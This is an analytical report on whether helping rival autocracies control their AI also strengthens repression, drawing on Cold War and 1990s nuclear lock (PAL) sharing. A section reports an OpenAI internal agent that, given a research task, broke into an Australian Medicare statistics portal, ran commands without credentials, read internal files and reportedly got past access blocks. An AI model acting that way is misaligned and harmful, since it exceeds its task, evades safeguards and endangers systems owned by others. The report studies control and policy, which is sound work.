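# Does helping a rival autocracy keep its AI under control also strengthen its repression?

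## The question and the terms it needs

States that compete over artificial intelligence may still want to help each other keep it under control. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), an independent body that the US Congress created in 2018, suggested that the United States might share certain safeguards for AI weapons with Russia and China. The United States did something similar with nuclear weapons when it told the Soviet Union about permissive action links (PALs), locks that prevent anyone from arming a weapon without a code held by higher command. It did so because a Soviet weapon that went off by mistake would have endangered Americans too. An AI counterpart would be a safety technology that a country would want its competitors to use.

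Some of those competitors are autocracies. An outside power that helps such a state keep its AI under control may also help the state control its people. This report is about how much such help strengthens repression, and whether anyone can provide the safety without strengthening repression.

One of the commissioners, Jason Matheny, was the founding director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. He discussed a working group with allies on AI collaboration and making allied systems work together in CSET's *AI War Games and the Challenge of China*, an interview about the Commission's recommendations. A lock for AI is a more unusual proposal because adversaries would also use it.

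The Commission set out its version in its final report of March 2021. In the chapter on weapons, NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, the commissioners asked the Departments of Defense and Energy to fund research on making advanced autonomous weapons hard to misuse, through standard ways to keep unauthorised people from operating them or changing their key parameters. They added that, "if appropriate", these methods "could be shared with Russia and China", and perhaps with other countries, to prevent the spread of such weapons or the loss of control over them.

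The sharing proposal was a small item in a long report, and the commissioners hedged it twice in one sentence. NSCAI's website summary of the chapter includes the research recommendation but omits the sentence about sharing. The same chapter opposes a global ban on autonomous weapons, partly because no one could verify it and partly because commitments from Russia and China, the prospective recipients, would probably be empty. The two positions are compatible because a ban relies on rivals keeping their promises, whereas a rival that fears theft or mutiny has its own reasons to adopt safeguards.

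In an endnote, NSCAI cited the sharing of PALs as the precedent but doubted that AI has an equivalent. A true equivalent would have to lower the risk of unauthorised or accidental escalation by an AI system without greatly improving that system's military performance. The commissioners thought that if one appeared, governments would have to consider cooperation case by case. Their test covers military performance but not what a more controllable system could do at home. The opening letter of the Commission's report, as quoted in TWZ's *U.S. ‘Not Prepared To Defend Or Compete’ With China On AI*, does describe China's use of AI as a "tool of repression and surveillance".

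In an autocracy, "human control" of AI means control by the ruler and the ruler's appointees, who direct the police and the censors as well as the laboratories. A technique that keeps an AI system obedient to them could also make it more useful for watching and coercing everyone else.

### Why outsiders have a stake

A country has reason to care about the safety of a rival's AI because the harm it causes can cross borders. *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security*, a 2025 commentary from the American research organisation RAND, lists the spread of dangerous biotechnology, crises that begin when an autonomous military system fails, and large accidents in economies that depend on AI. China builds and deploys some of the most advanced systems, so their safety matters to the United States whatever it thinks of the Chinese government. The German Marshall Fund's *Prospects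 for US-China Cooperation to Reduce AI Risks* adds cyberattacks and the loss of human control over critical decisions to the shared dangers.

Most items on that list are forecasts. A smaller but similar harm happened in June 2026, when an AI agent belonging to the American company OpenAI broke into an Australian government website. An AI agent is an AI model that uses software tools to work through a task over many steps. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the episode from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament.

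The internal agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and its task was to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Between about 4 and 5 a.m. Australian time on 19 June, it turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public portal with figures on Australia's universal health insurance scheme. It found a way to make the portal's server carry out instructions sent through the public interface, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file and read it back. According to the AI Incident Database, a public register of such cases, the agent reportedly got past repeated access blocks.

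OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, by emailing an inbox for security tips from the public at Services Australia, the agency in charge of the portal. The government was responsible for some of the later delay. Staff found the email about 36 hours after it arrived, during a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. Information Age reports that the news reached the prime minister's office nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

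Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public from New York on 24 September, Australian time. In the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), he said that a forensic investigation was under way with help from the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, and would look for other affected government systems. He also described the breach in a speech at the United Nations. Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (2026) reports that he told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the late disclosure. *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026), from China's state news agency, Xinhua, quotes Albanese's deputy, Richard Marles, calling the delay "utterly unacceptable" and the impact "relatively minor". The files held aggregated statistics and no individual's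 medical data. A government taskforce is to determine whether the breach was illegal and whether Australian law is adequate for AI of this kind. Government agencies also began a rapid review, and the breach has strengthened the government's case for a dedicated AI safety law in 2027.

This is a mild example of the dangers on RAND's list, because it did little harm and the company's home country is an ally. But a state threatened by a rival's AI could be in the same position as Australia, which had no say in how OpenAI confined its agents, could not have watched them, and depended on the company to learn that anything had gone wrong. The one protection Australia controlled was fixing the portal before someone found the flaw. A state that defends itself well has less need to care how foreigners control their AI, at least where the danger is intrusion into its computers. Computer security does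 not protect it from a foreign autonomous weapon that opens fire by mistake.

If the agent had come from a laboratory in a rival autocracy, Australia would have had the same interest in seeing it brought under control, but the people doing that might also have answered to a security ministry.

### Three meanings of "controllable"

People arguing about sharing safety technology can easily confuse different meanings of "control", and the Commission's chapter is an example. The features it wanted to fund would mostly keep the wrong people from using a weapon, but its endnote on PALs is also about escalation by an AI system, which can happen without the wrong people being involved. Naming each meaning helps avoid this confusion.

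*Restraint* means that the AI does not act on its own. The Medicare agent lacked restraint. Someone asked it for research on medical spending, and it broke into a server.

*Access control* means that unauthorised people cannot use the system. For example, a militia that captures an armed drone cannot start it.

*Obedience* means the system does what its owner orders. A police drone is obedient, for example, if it fires on a crowd when the interior minister tells it to.

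A machine can have some of these properties and lack others. A rifle, for example, has restraint and obedience but not access control. It does not fire on its own, and it nearly always fires when someone pulls the trigger, whether that person is its owner or a thief. An AI system could in principle stay within its task and work only for authorised users, yet still refuse some of their orders. Foreigners would have little to fear from its accidents, and an oppressive owner would find it frustrating to use. Whether anyone can build such a system, and whether an autocrat would accept it, are separate questions.

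Nuclear planners have an older pair of terms for much the same ideas. *Negative control* is assurance that a weapon or AI system will not act without a valid order. *Positive control* is assurance that it will act when it receives one. Restraint and access control both fall under negative control, since restraint means the system does not act without an order and access control means it does not act on an order from the wrong person. Obedience corresponds to positive control.

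Positive and negative control can conflict. NSCAI cites public reports that Russia once installed a "dead hand", a system to automate the authorisation of nuclear launches. Such a system raises positive control and lowers negative control, because retaliation no longer depends on a living commander. To protect negative control, the Commission proposes that each nuclear power publicly commit to letting only human beings authorise the use of nuclear weapons. For the same purpose, it suggests "automated escalation tripwires", which would keep military AI systems from escalating a conflict in specified situations without human intervention.

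Outsiders mainly need negative control from a rival, and the rival's police mainly need positive control, but the division holds only roughly. An operator who wants to halt a runaway agent needs the agent, or the machinery around it, to respond to a command, which is a form of positive control with obvious value for safety. The relevant distinction may then be between obedience to commands that halt the system and obedience to commands that use it against someone.

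AI also makes it harder to tell when a system is acting "without a valid order". A nuclear weapon does one thing, so it is clear whether an order covers it. An agent with a general task takes many small steps that nobody ordered individually. The Medicare agent had a valid order, but the steps it took to fulfil it caused the problem. NSCAI considered the same issue for weapons. It argued that once a human has authorised an attack on a group of targets, the system may complete the later steps by itself, and that requiring a human to approve every step would be "neither realistic nor desirable". It preferred built-in points at which the system halts until a human has reviewed its status and authorised it to continue. These would come more often for a weapon that spends a long time in a changing city than for one under water or in space. Negative control over an AI system therefore depends on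 how broadly its makers define what each order covers.

In both definitions, a "valid" order is one that comes from the proper authority through the proper channel, whether or not it is lawful or decent. The Commission could take some lawfulness and decency for granted in the United States, where military lawyers advise commanders on the use of force and the Pentagon publishes its policy on autonomous weapons. It wrote that the corresponding procedures in Russia and China are "secret, if they exist at all". The same technique for making a system respond only to valid orders will therefore guarantee very different things under the two kinds of government.

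### Safety techniques and the ruler's problem

In this report, a *safety technique* is any method for making an AI system's behaviour predictable, correctable or bounded, including training methods and procedures such as incident reporting (OpenAI's September email is a recent example). A technique is *dual use* if it serves both a protective purpose and a harmful one. RAND applies the label mainly to safety research that could make Chinese AI more capable, and so make China a stronger competitor. Helping repression is a different harm, because a method could make a model more useful to a censor without making it more capable, and improving a model's general ability might do little for the police in particular.

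*Alignment training* shapes a model's behaviour to fit chosen values or rules, whoever chooses them. The most common example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and the model learns to produce the kind they rate highly. RAND points out that the raters can reward the ideology of the Chinese Communist Party just as well as attachment to freedom and equality.

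*Loss of control* occurs when an AI system acts against its operators' wishes in ways they cannot promptly stop. The Medicare breach is a marginal example. OpenAI did not stop the agent in time because it did not know what the agent was doing, and no published account describes the agent resisting an attempt to shut it down. In the graver cases people fear, operators would see the system misbehaving and still be unable to stop it.

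The *agency problem of repression* is a ruler's dependence on soldiers, police and officials who may shirk, refuse orders or turn on the ruler. For example, a conscript ordered to shoot at demonstrators may aim over their heads. NSCAI raised a related problem in an endnote to its discussion of nuclear command. It noted that leaders might give machines launch authority if they trust machines more than people to carry out the order, and that a political agreement between states is unlikely to address that motive.

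## The United States tells the Soviet Union about nuclear locks, 1961–1963

A government that keeps nuclear weapons ready for war has to leave them with people who could fire them without permission. This was awkward for the United States around 1960, because many of its weapons in Europe were on or beside aircraft and missiles that its allies operated. American engineers developed a lock called the permissive action link to address the problem, and by the end of 1962 an American official was describing it in public so that the Soviet government would learn about it.

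The push for locks came from Congress. In November and December 1960, members of its Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured bases of NATO, the Western military alliance. American law required the warheads at these bases to stay in American custody. Chet Holifield, who went on the tour, recalled at a closed hearing of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962) that this was "just a token custody on our part". He worried about sabotage in countries with unstable governments, and about someone seizing the weapons in a "Colonel's Revolt".

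The visitors had seen armed aircraft on the runway with foreign pilots in the cockpits and a young American sentry with a carbine. In the usual telling, they asked the sentry at a German airfield what he would do if the pilot took off without permission, and he said he would shoot the pilot. Harold Agnew, a weapons physicist advising the committee, told him to shoot the bomb instead. Agnew also suggested an electronic lock on the weapon, with Americans holding the master control.

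### How an early lock worked

The simplest type was a mechanical combination lock, at first with three digits. Certain bombs could not fire without an arming plug in a socket. The lock covered that socket, and the plug was kept in a separate safe that could destroy its contents. To allow the bomb's use, higher command sent the American custodian the authorisation and the combination. The custodian dialled the number and uncovered the socket, and the crew inserted the plug. The bomb then worked as it always had.

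Bombs for other aircraft and warheads for longer-range missiles were to have an electromechanical version of the lock, a switch inside the weapon. To make the weapon operable, the crew plugged in a portable device and entered the correct number, which had four digits by most accounts.

These locks were fairly weak. A three-digit lock has 1,000 combinations, so a thief trying one every ten seconds would get through them all in under three hours. A fourth digit extends that to about 28 hours. Weapons designers also recognised that a competent person could wire around the early electrical locks without knowing the number. Later, more complex locks disabled the weapon if someone tried this. The early ones mostly delayed unauthorised use, which still helped against a pilot acting on impulse or a unit whose headquarters would soon notice that something was wrong.

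Before the lock, the officer beside the weapon had everything he needed to use it, and only his orders, his training and perhaps a sentry held him back. Afterwards he also needed a numeric code, and someone hundreds of miles away could veto the weapon's use by withholding it. In the terms of the previous section, the lock increased negative control. It did nothing to ensure that the officer would fire once he received the code, and it added one more reason why he might be unable to.

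### Kennedy's order for the weapons in Europe

President John F. Kennedy ordered the locks on 6 June 1962, in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). He committed the government to buying them for every nuclear weapon it had sent or would send to NATO commands. The order covered American units as well as allied ones.

Kennedy was acting on a memorandum of 29 May from his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner. Wiesner listed four things that a lock might be for, from the easiest to the hardest:

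- stopping a single psychotic individual
- meeting the legal and political requirements of American control
- preventing unauthorised use by American or allied forces in a tense period or in actual combat
- making a weapon useless to an organised group or a foreign power that took it by force

He thought existing precautions already went some way towards the first aim, for which the available hardware would give "probably decisive" protection. He was also confident that the hardware would deter troops from using the weapons without orders. It could not fully protect a seized weapon; for that, engineers would have to develop a weapon that destroyed itself when anyone tried to get past the lock.

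Wiesner offered five programmes of increasing breadth. The smallest would cover the Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs for allied aircraft on quick alert, at a cost of $2.9 million, by June 1963. Kennedy chose the largest, which would cover all the weapons in the European theatre, including those on American aircraft carriers in European waters, for $23.4 million by August 1964. That programme included no specific hardware for the Davy Crockett, because the engineers had not worked out how to lock a missile so small and likely to be so close to the front.

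The breadth of the order annoyed some of the people who had asked for locks. Holifield told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy hearing that the programme had gone further than he and his colleagues anticipated. They wanted locks where foreigners could reach the weapons, and saw little point in locks that might delay the use of weapons on American ships. General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who was testifying, agreed. He said communications would be "tenuous" in a nuclear war, and American troops might be unable to use their weapons if an explosion destroyed the headquarters that held the code. He said the United States could "be disarmed in effect" by a device that engineers had rushed into service.

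Lemnitzer had a point, because on its tour the committee had found a base that relied on commercial and local telephone lines to reach the supreme commander in Paris. Wiesner answered that any system of control already needed a way to send the order to fire, and that the combination could travel by the same route. This is reasonable, but it assumes that a commander who has lost contact should not fire, which the generals disputed. The Joint Chiefs argued that "no single device can be expected to increase both safety and readiness". To soothe them, officials renamed the "prescribed action link" the "permissive action link".

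When the Cuban missile crisis began a few weeks after the hearing, the Jupiter missiles in Turkey did not yet have locks, and Turkey controlled the missiles but not the warheads. So, on Kennedy's instructions, the Joint Chiefs ordered the American commander there to destroy the missiles if anyone tried to launch them without the president's permission.

The programme then became more urgent, at least officially. The National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963), dated March, covered the weapons in NATO. But according to the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963), officials decided in August to wait for a feasibility report before choosing whether to lock the Minuteman, a long-range missile based in underground silos in the United States. The work in Europe also took much longer than Wiesner's schedule. In 1974, during a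 conflict between two NATO members, apparently Greece and Turkey, the defense secretary learned that many short-range weapons still had no PAL. The military took two more years to finish the work.

### The lock and the habits of the people using it

A lock of this kind centralises control only if somebody keeps the code away from the weapon. Wiesner wrote that the numbers could be held "at any echelon of command", and that in an emergency the president could release them to the American custodian in the field. The weapons would then return to their previous state of readiness and control. With the same hardware, the decision could therefore rest with the president, a general in Paris or a captain in a bunker, depending on who held the code.

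The best-known example comes from Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer who became a scholar of nuclear command. Blair reported that the Air Force eventually received coded locks for its Minuteman missiles, but that commanders set the code to eight zeros, which every crew knew, so that it would not slow down a launch. If he was right, the locks provided no protection into the 1970s, while civilian leaders believed they did. The Air Force has denied that eight zeros were ever the code. The public evidence doesn't settle whether to believe a former officer or an institution with an obvious interest in the answer, but Blair's account is consistent with what the Joint Chiefs had said they wanted in 1962.

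This matters for the Soviet case because an outsider who shares the idea of a lock cannot control how the recipient sets it up. Soviet leaders could have used locks to keep every decision in Moscow, or their generals could have treated the locks as American officers allegedly did.

### How the idea reached Moscow

The idea of nuclear locks was never very secret, though the papers about the hardware were. A magazine article had described it in 1961, before Kennedy's order. Kennedy and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had decided that the Soviet leadership should learn of the American locks. On 19 December 1962, less than two months after the missile crisis, John McNaughton, a Pentagon official close to McNamara, described them in general terms at an international arms control symposium at the University of Michigan in Ann Arbor.

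American scientists also reportedly explained PALs to Soviet colleagues, with the administration's approval, at the 1963 Pugwash conference in Dubrovnik, Yugoslavia. The Pugwash conferences let scientists from both sides of the Cold War discuss weapons without formally representing their governments. A meeting in Chicago was another channel for this information.

The useful part of what the United States shared was the idea that a weapon can have a lock and that the combination can be kept somewhere else. Thomas Schelling, an economist who worked on nuclear strategy, remarked that the idea was simple enough for a 12-year-old. The United States did not hand over a lock or a blueprint, and did not need to, since a country that could build a hydrogen bomb could presumably build a combination lock to go over a socket. Soviet engineers could then design and fit their own locks without trusting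 American equipment or showing any American the inside of their weapons.

Sharing only the general idea of the locks also protected the United States, because a detailed drawing might have revealed how to defeat an American lock or something about the weapon around it.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding uses this distinction to explain such transfers in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024). He compares cases in which the United States considered helping another nuclear power secure its weapons, including the Soviet Union in the 1960s and China and Pakistan decades later. In each case Americans had some reason to want the other arsenal under firm control, so the wish to avoid accidents cannot by itself explain why the United States shared some technologies and withheld others. Ding argues that the decision depends on how complex the technology is. A simple safeguard can be explained in a speech,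 but a complex one requires know-how that engineers can pass on only by working together. Because that work exposes sensitive details, it requires trust and established ties between the two technical communities.

RAND draws a somewhat different lesson from the history of PALs, that a record of engagement between experts can be critical to later cooperation. RAND and Ding disagree less than it seems. Pugwash was a form of expert contact, and it helped to have somewhere to talk. But the Americans and Soviets who met in Dubrovnik had not worked together in laboratories, and McNaughton's speech required only an audience. Ding's argument seems stronger for the early locks, but a handful of cases can't prove the general rule, and many technologies fall between a combination lock and a safeguard that takes years of joint work.

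### Why the Americans told them, and the objection about alerts

The United States told the Soviet Union about the locks mainly because of the Cuban missile crisis. The Soviet Union did not put its missile forces on full alert in October 1962, even though the confrontation was serious. Officials in the Kennedy administration suspected that Soviet leaders lacked confidence in their command-and-control procedures and so did not want to bring the missiles closer to firing. The administration concluded that both countries would be safer if the civilian leadership in Moscow had firmer control of its weapons.

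The main objection to telling the Soviet Union about the locks was that it might then go to full missile alert in the next crisis. If the suspicion was correct, Soviet doubts about the weapons had just kept a great many missiles off alert during the most dangerous weeks of the Cold War, and locks would remove those doubts.

The objection is a case of *risk compensation*, which means taking more risk because a safeguard makes each risky act safer. Suppose an officer has a small chance p of firing without orders on each day of full alert, and the country spends d days on full alert over a decade. The risk of an unauthorized firing over that decade is roughly p times d. If a lock halves p but also leads the government to double d, that risk stays about the same. Full alert also carries dangers that a lock doesn't reduce. The leadership may get a false warning of attack and send out a valid code,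 or the other side may see the preparations and decide to strike first.

The American military's behaviour suggests that the worry was realistic. American commanders resisted PALs for years. They eventually accepted them because the locks let them spread out their weapons in a tense period, making them harder to destroy, without losing control over their use. That may well have been a good trade, because weapons bunched together in a few places encourage a first strike. But the locks did change how the United States was prepared to handle its weapons, and there is no reason to think that Soviet commanders would have responded differently.

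The case for telling the Soviet Union about locks is strong if a rogue or panicking officer was most likely to start a nuclear war. It is weaker if the main danger was a hasty decision by leaders, because locks did little to prevent one and any fuller alerts they encouraged would have made that danger worse. Kennedy's officials leaned towards the view that rogue or panicking officers were the greater danger. Nobody has shown that locks caused the Soviet Union to raise its alerts, but this is only weak evidence that the officials were right, since governments choose alert levels for many reasons and kept most of the relevant records secret.

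### Did the disclosure make a difference?

The Soviet Union adopted locks. Western research from the 1980s describes PALs on its shorter-range nuclear weapons and comparable mechanical and electronic locks on its strategic ones. Marshal Vladimir Tolubko, who commanded the Strategic Rocket Forces, wrote in 1984 and 1986 that modern Soviet missiles had automated functions of this kind. He also reportedly acknowledged that the Soviets had received the early American information.

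So the Soviets received the message and adopted locks at some point, but it is much less clear whether the message was the reason. Tolubko was writing more than 20 years later, and the Soviets may not have needed the information. Their leadership had its own reasons to worry about officers with usable nuclear weapons, and the Americans thought they had seen evidence of that worry in October 1962.

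Later contacts add no evidence of American influence. In 1965 a government committee under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy defense secretary, recommended that the United States consider helping Britain, France and the Soviet Union with safety devices for their weapons. One item is deleted from the published recommendation. It may well have been locks, since a member of the committee recalled discussing PALs for other nuclear powers. Some years later, American negotiators at talks on preventing nuclear accidents were prepared to tell the Soviets more about PALs. One of them, Sidney Graybeal, said the Soviets showed no interest and the Americans kept the information to themselves. The Soviets may already have had locks they were happy with, or they may not have wanted to reveal what they lacked by asking questions.

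The effect of the disclosure depends on *counterfactual availability*, or how soon a rival would have a technique anyway, through its own research or from published work. Nuclear locks are a simple idea, and the Soviet Union would probably have had it soon. The disclosure might have brought Soviet locks forward by a few years, or persuaded a sceptical general that they were practical because the Americans used them. If the Soviets would have developed locks anyway, both the good and the harm of the disclosure were modest, because the Soviet leadership would have ended up with much the same control over its weapons.

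### What the lock did for the Kremlin

A lock with its code in Moscow moves the decision to use a nuclear missile from its commander to the leadership. Any government would want this, especially one that fears its own army, because an officer who controls a working nuclear weapon can bargain with it in a coup. When generals in Algeria rebelled against President Charles de Gaulle in the early 1960s, the French government reportedly ordered the detonation of a nuclear test device there to keep it from the rebels. A reliable lock on the device would have reduced that danger.

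De Gaulle was an elected president facing a mutiny, but in the Soviet Union the same lock would have protected a one-party dictatorship against its own commanders. Holifield treated a "Colonel's Revolt" in a NATO ally's forces as a threat to guard against, and Wiesner assumed in his list of aims that leaders should prevail over the people holding the weapons. In Moscow, that assumption favours the Politburo. The lock would have reduced the risk of mutiny, which is one part of the agency problem of repression.

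No one in the American debate is known to have objected on these grounds. Lemnitzer and the Joint Chiefs worried about readiness, and the critics of disclosure worried about Soviet alerts. Dan Caldwell, a political scientist who reconstructed the episode in 1987, reported that members of the administration apparently thought centralised civilian control of Soviet weapons was in both countries' interest. They apparently saw the Kremlin's firmer hold on its commanders as the purpose of disclosure. Steven Miller, writing in 1993 about assistance to newer nuclear states, raised a serious legal objection, that such help could breach the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. Someone may have raised the domestic question in a paper that is still classified, but if so, it did not change the policy.

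The omission is understandable because, for Americans in 1962, the realistic alternative to a Soviet missile under the Politburo's control was one under a colonel's control, which would have been more frightening without making any Soviet citizen freer. A lock also protects whoever holds power at the centre, which is not always the current ruler. Locks on warheads could not have stopped Nikita Khrushchev's colleagues in the party leadership from removing him in October 1964.

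More importantly, governments do not police their citizens with nuclear weapons. On 2 June 1962, four days before Kennedy signed his order, Soviet troops shot at striking workers in the southern city of Novocherkassk and killed more than 20 people. Matvei Shaposhnikov, a general at the scene, had refused an order to send his tanks against the marchers. A lock that prevents people from firing without permission could not have made him obey.

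## China and Pakistan ask for nuclear locks, 1990–2003

China asked the United States for help with nuclear locks more than once, including in the years after June 1989. That month the army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in Beijing, and some soldiers refused to take part. Those refusals gave the Chinese Communist Party reason to doubt its troops, and a lock would stop them from using nuclear weapons without permission. This makes China the closest nuclear precedent for helping an autocracy control its AI.

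China was interested in PALs before the crackdown, though the timing of the requests suggests that the crackdown prompted them. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026), by a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, gives the fullest first-hand account. In the early 1980s Harold Agnew, the physicist who had suggested locks for the bombs in Europe, visited China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur as a private citizen. His hosts asked for help with PALs, and he took the request back to Washington. Officials at the Department of Energy, which oversees the American weapons laboratories, refused, saying the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. Agnew thought the refusal was very short-sighted.

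The Non-Proliferation Treaty was a weak reason to refuse China. It forbids helping a "non-nuclear-weapon State" make or acquire nuclear weapons, but any country that exploded one before 1967 counts as a nuclear-weapon state, and China had done so in 1964. The treaty also forbids giving anyone a nuclear weapon or control over one, but a lock is neither. American secrecy law was a stronger obstacle, at least to sharing details of how a lock fits into a warhead.

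### The visits between laboratories

Yang Fujia, a nuclear physicist at Fudan University in Shanghai, arranged many of the early contacts. In June 1988 he brought five scientists from the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons, to Los Alamos. One was Yu Min, known as the father of the Chinese hydrogen bomb. The next year Yang invited John Hopkins, who led the weapons programme at Los Alamos, to Lop Nur. The Tiananmen crackdown delayed the trip until June 1990.

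Hopkins travelled with his wife Adele, a chemist at the laboratory, and three people who worked on foreign intelligence. One of the three, Danny Stillman, had led the laboratory's intelligence division from 1978 to 1992, according to his statement in a lawsuit over a book about his visits to China (Stillman, 2001, *Declaration of Danny B. Stillman*). According to Hecker, the Chinese knew that only the Hopkinses were full-fledged weapons scientists but still gave the group extraordinary access.

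The Americans learned about the geology and depth of China's test tunnels, which later helped the United States estimate the power of Chinese weapons more precisely (The Foreign Service Journal, 2026). In return, they offered expertise in tracking nuclear material and monitoring arms control agreements.

In February 1994 Yang brought a delegation to Los Alamos and the two other American weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. The delegation included General Qian Shaojun, a senior official in China's military science commission. The visitors asked to see the Nevada Test Site, since Hopkins had seen Lop Nur, but the Department of Energy refused.

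Hecker went to China that March. The Soviet Union had collapsed a little over two years earlier, and his laboratory was helping Russian institutes protect their nuclear material. He wanted to know whether China had similar problems. At a civilian institute in Beijing he found that safety and security practices were "lax or non-existent".

He and his colleagues then wrote a paper for the Department of Energy about possible cooperation. They concluded that China had built its arsenal mainly for reliability and depended on careful handling to keep it safe. Chinese warheads apparently lacked fire- and impact-resistant explosives and one-point safety, which means that a warhead produces no significant nuclear explosion if its conventional explosive goes off at a single point. The Chinese had made overtures about warhead safety and security, and Hecker's group mentioned the earlier request for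 PALs. The group thought Russia might have helped China with locks by then.

In October Hecker took four colleagues to the academy's headquarters at Mianyang, in Sichuan. Their hosts talked openly about many things, including the Tiananmen protests, and said they were particularly interested in working together on warhead safety and security. They did not mention that the academy was conducting a nuclear test at Lop Nur that week. Hecker recommended warhead safety as one of four subjects for a joint programme.

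The State Department approved a programme but limited it to non-proliferation and the protection of nuclear material. Officials from six agencies supervised it. They worried about Chinese espionage and about possible Chinese links to the missile and nuclear programmes of Pakistan and North Korea.

Over the next few years the two sides held workshops on physical protection (the fences, sensors and guards around a site) and on methods of accounting for nuclear material. In June 1998 they showed Chinese officials a complete system at the civilian institute in Beijing. The Americans also shared ideas about personnel reliability, which involves screening people who work with weapons or nuclear material and watching them for signs of trouble. A foreign adviser can explain how to run these checks, but the host government decides what makes a person unreliable, and a one-party state may count political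 doubts as a reason.

The Chinese weapons designers mainly wanted something else. Hu Side, who headed the academy in the 1990s, later told Hecker that only about 100 of its 20,000 employees worked on protecting and accounting for nuclear material. The programme grew, but Hecker's laboratory lost its close ties with the warhead designers, whose involvement any work on locks would have required.

### What a modern lock would have given away

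By the 1990s, American locks were far more sophisticated than the combination locks of 1962. According to public descriptions, the most advanced type, the Category F PAL, has a 12-digit code, and the weapon disables itself after too many wrong entries.

The code's length and the limit on tries both matter. A machine that can enter 1,000 codes a second would get through every six-digit code in about 17 minutes and every 12-digit code in about 32 years. If the lock allows only ten tries, the machine's speed no longer helps, and a thief's chance of guessing the code is one in 100,000 with six digits and one in 100 billion with 12.

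A thief would therefore do better to wire around the lock than to guess the code. Designers of modern weapons guard against this by placing the lock deep inside the warhead, and some weapons destroy parts they need to work if someone tampers with them. The Nautilus Institute's *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*, on nuclear command and control in regional powers, calls the modern lock "integral to the design of the warhead" and difficult, though not impossible, to bypass.

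This is why such a lock is hard to share. An engineer has to work out where to interrupt the firing circuit, which parts a thief could replace, and how to ruin the weapon without setting it off. That requires knowing how the warhead works. American advisers would have had to study Chinese warheads, which China might not have allowed, or explain the method using American ones.

They would also have had to explain how people attack locks, since each protective feature is meant to stop some method of attack. American officials feared that this would teach China how to defeat American locks. The fear was reasonable for the details of a Category F device, but much less so for the general idea of limiting the number of tries, which was already familiar from bank cards. The difficulty fits Ding's view that sharing complex safeguards takes more trust between the two countries than sharing simple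 ones.

### Tiananmen, the Cox report and the end of the exchanges

Helping China would also have been politically difficult. In February 1990 Congress wrote sanctions for the Tiananmen killings into law, suspending civil nuclear cooperation and licences to export weapons and crime-control equipment to China. An administration would have had trouble explaining to the public why it had given Chinese generals nuclear technology, even technology that made their weapons harder to use.

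In 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox, a California Republican, to investigate whether American satellite companies had given China missile technology. That October the inquiry expanded to cover the weapons laboratories. The public version of the Cox report appeared in May 1999 and accused China of stealing design information on every thermonuclear warhead then deployed on American ballistic missiles.

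Johnston, Panofsky and other scholars at Stanford University disputed much of this in *The Cox Committee Report* (1999). They objected that the committee offered little evidence beyond an agent who had approached the Americans with some data on one warhead, and that readers could not tell how much China had learned through its own research or from published material.

A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah, reporting to the director of central intelligence, did find that China had obtained classified warhead information by spying, and that this had probably sped up its work. The panel still wanted the government to assess the laboratory contacts separately, because they might be valuable for safety and for command and control. Hecker notes that no one has proved the accusations of Chinese spying at Los Alamos. He has a stake in the matter, having run the laboratory for much of the period, but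 he draws a fair distinction between evidence that China stole secrets and evidence that it stole them through a programme on fences and accounting.

The distinction made little difference in 1999. American agencies and Congress discouraged contact, and the Chinese government cut its ties with the Department of Energy's laboratories. When Hecker tried to revive the exchanges in 2004, General Qian wanted a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and had benefited both sides. Linton Brooks, who ran the American nuclear weapons complex, got Bush administration officials to agree that it had been legal, but not that it had been beneficial. The report had also embarrassed the Chinese scientists, because much of the Chinese public believed it and now thought the country's nuclear heroes had copied others' work.

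Cooperation with China's civilian nuclear institutes resumed, and the two countries opened a joint training centre near Beijing in 2016. Hecker believes this work also improved security at military sites, but says he cannot tell how much of it the weapons complex adopted. Rivalry has since halted official cooperation. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-governmental organisation, experts must now keep the conversation going, and they met at the centre in July 2026 (NTI, 2026).

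### Would a lock have helped the Party?

No American official is known to have argued that locks would secure the Party's hold on the army. In Hecker's account, American officials worried about spying and proliferation. Tiananmen made cooperation embarrassing and delayed one trip, but he reports no discussion of what a lock would do inside China. Congress had stopped sales of equipment that the Chinese police might use, but it seems nobody applied the same thinking to the army's nuclear weapons.

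If they had, they would probably have found a small effect. China is generally thought to have kept most of its warheads apart from its missiles in peacetime, under the Central Military Commission, which the Party controls. A missile commander who wanted to defy Beijing would first have had to get hold of a warhead. A lock would have added a second barrier, which would have mattered most in a crisis, after the warheads had left storage.

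China had some reason to fear a nuclear mutiny. During the Cultural Revolution, Mao Zedong's campaign against his opponents in the late 1960s, the military commander in Xinjiang reportedly threatened to seize the nuclear facilities there. A lock would have weakened such a threat and so helped Mao against a regional commander. But American locks would not have helped the Party in 1989, when it survived because enough infantry and tank crews obeyed, or later, when it kept the army loyal through promotions, purges and political officers.

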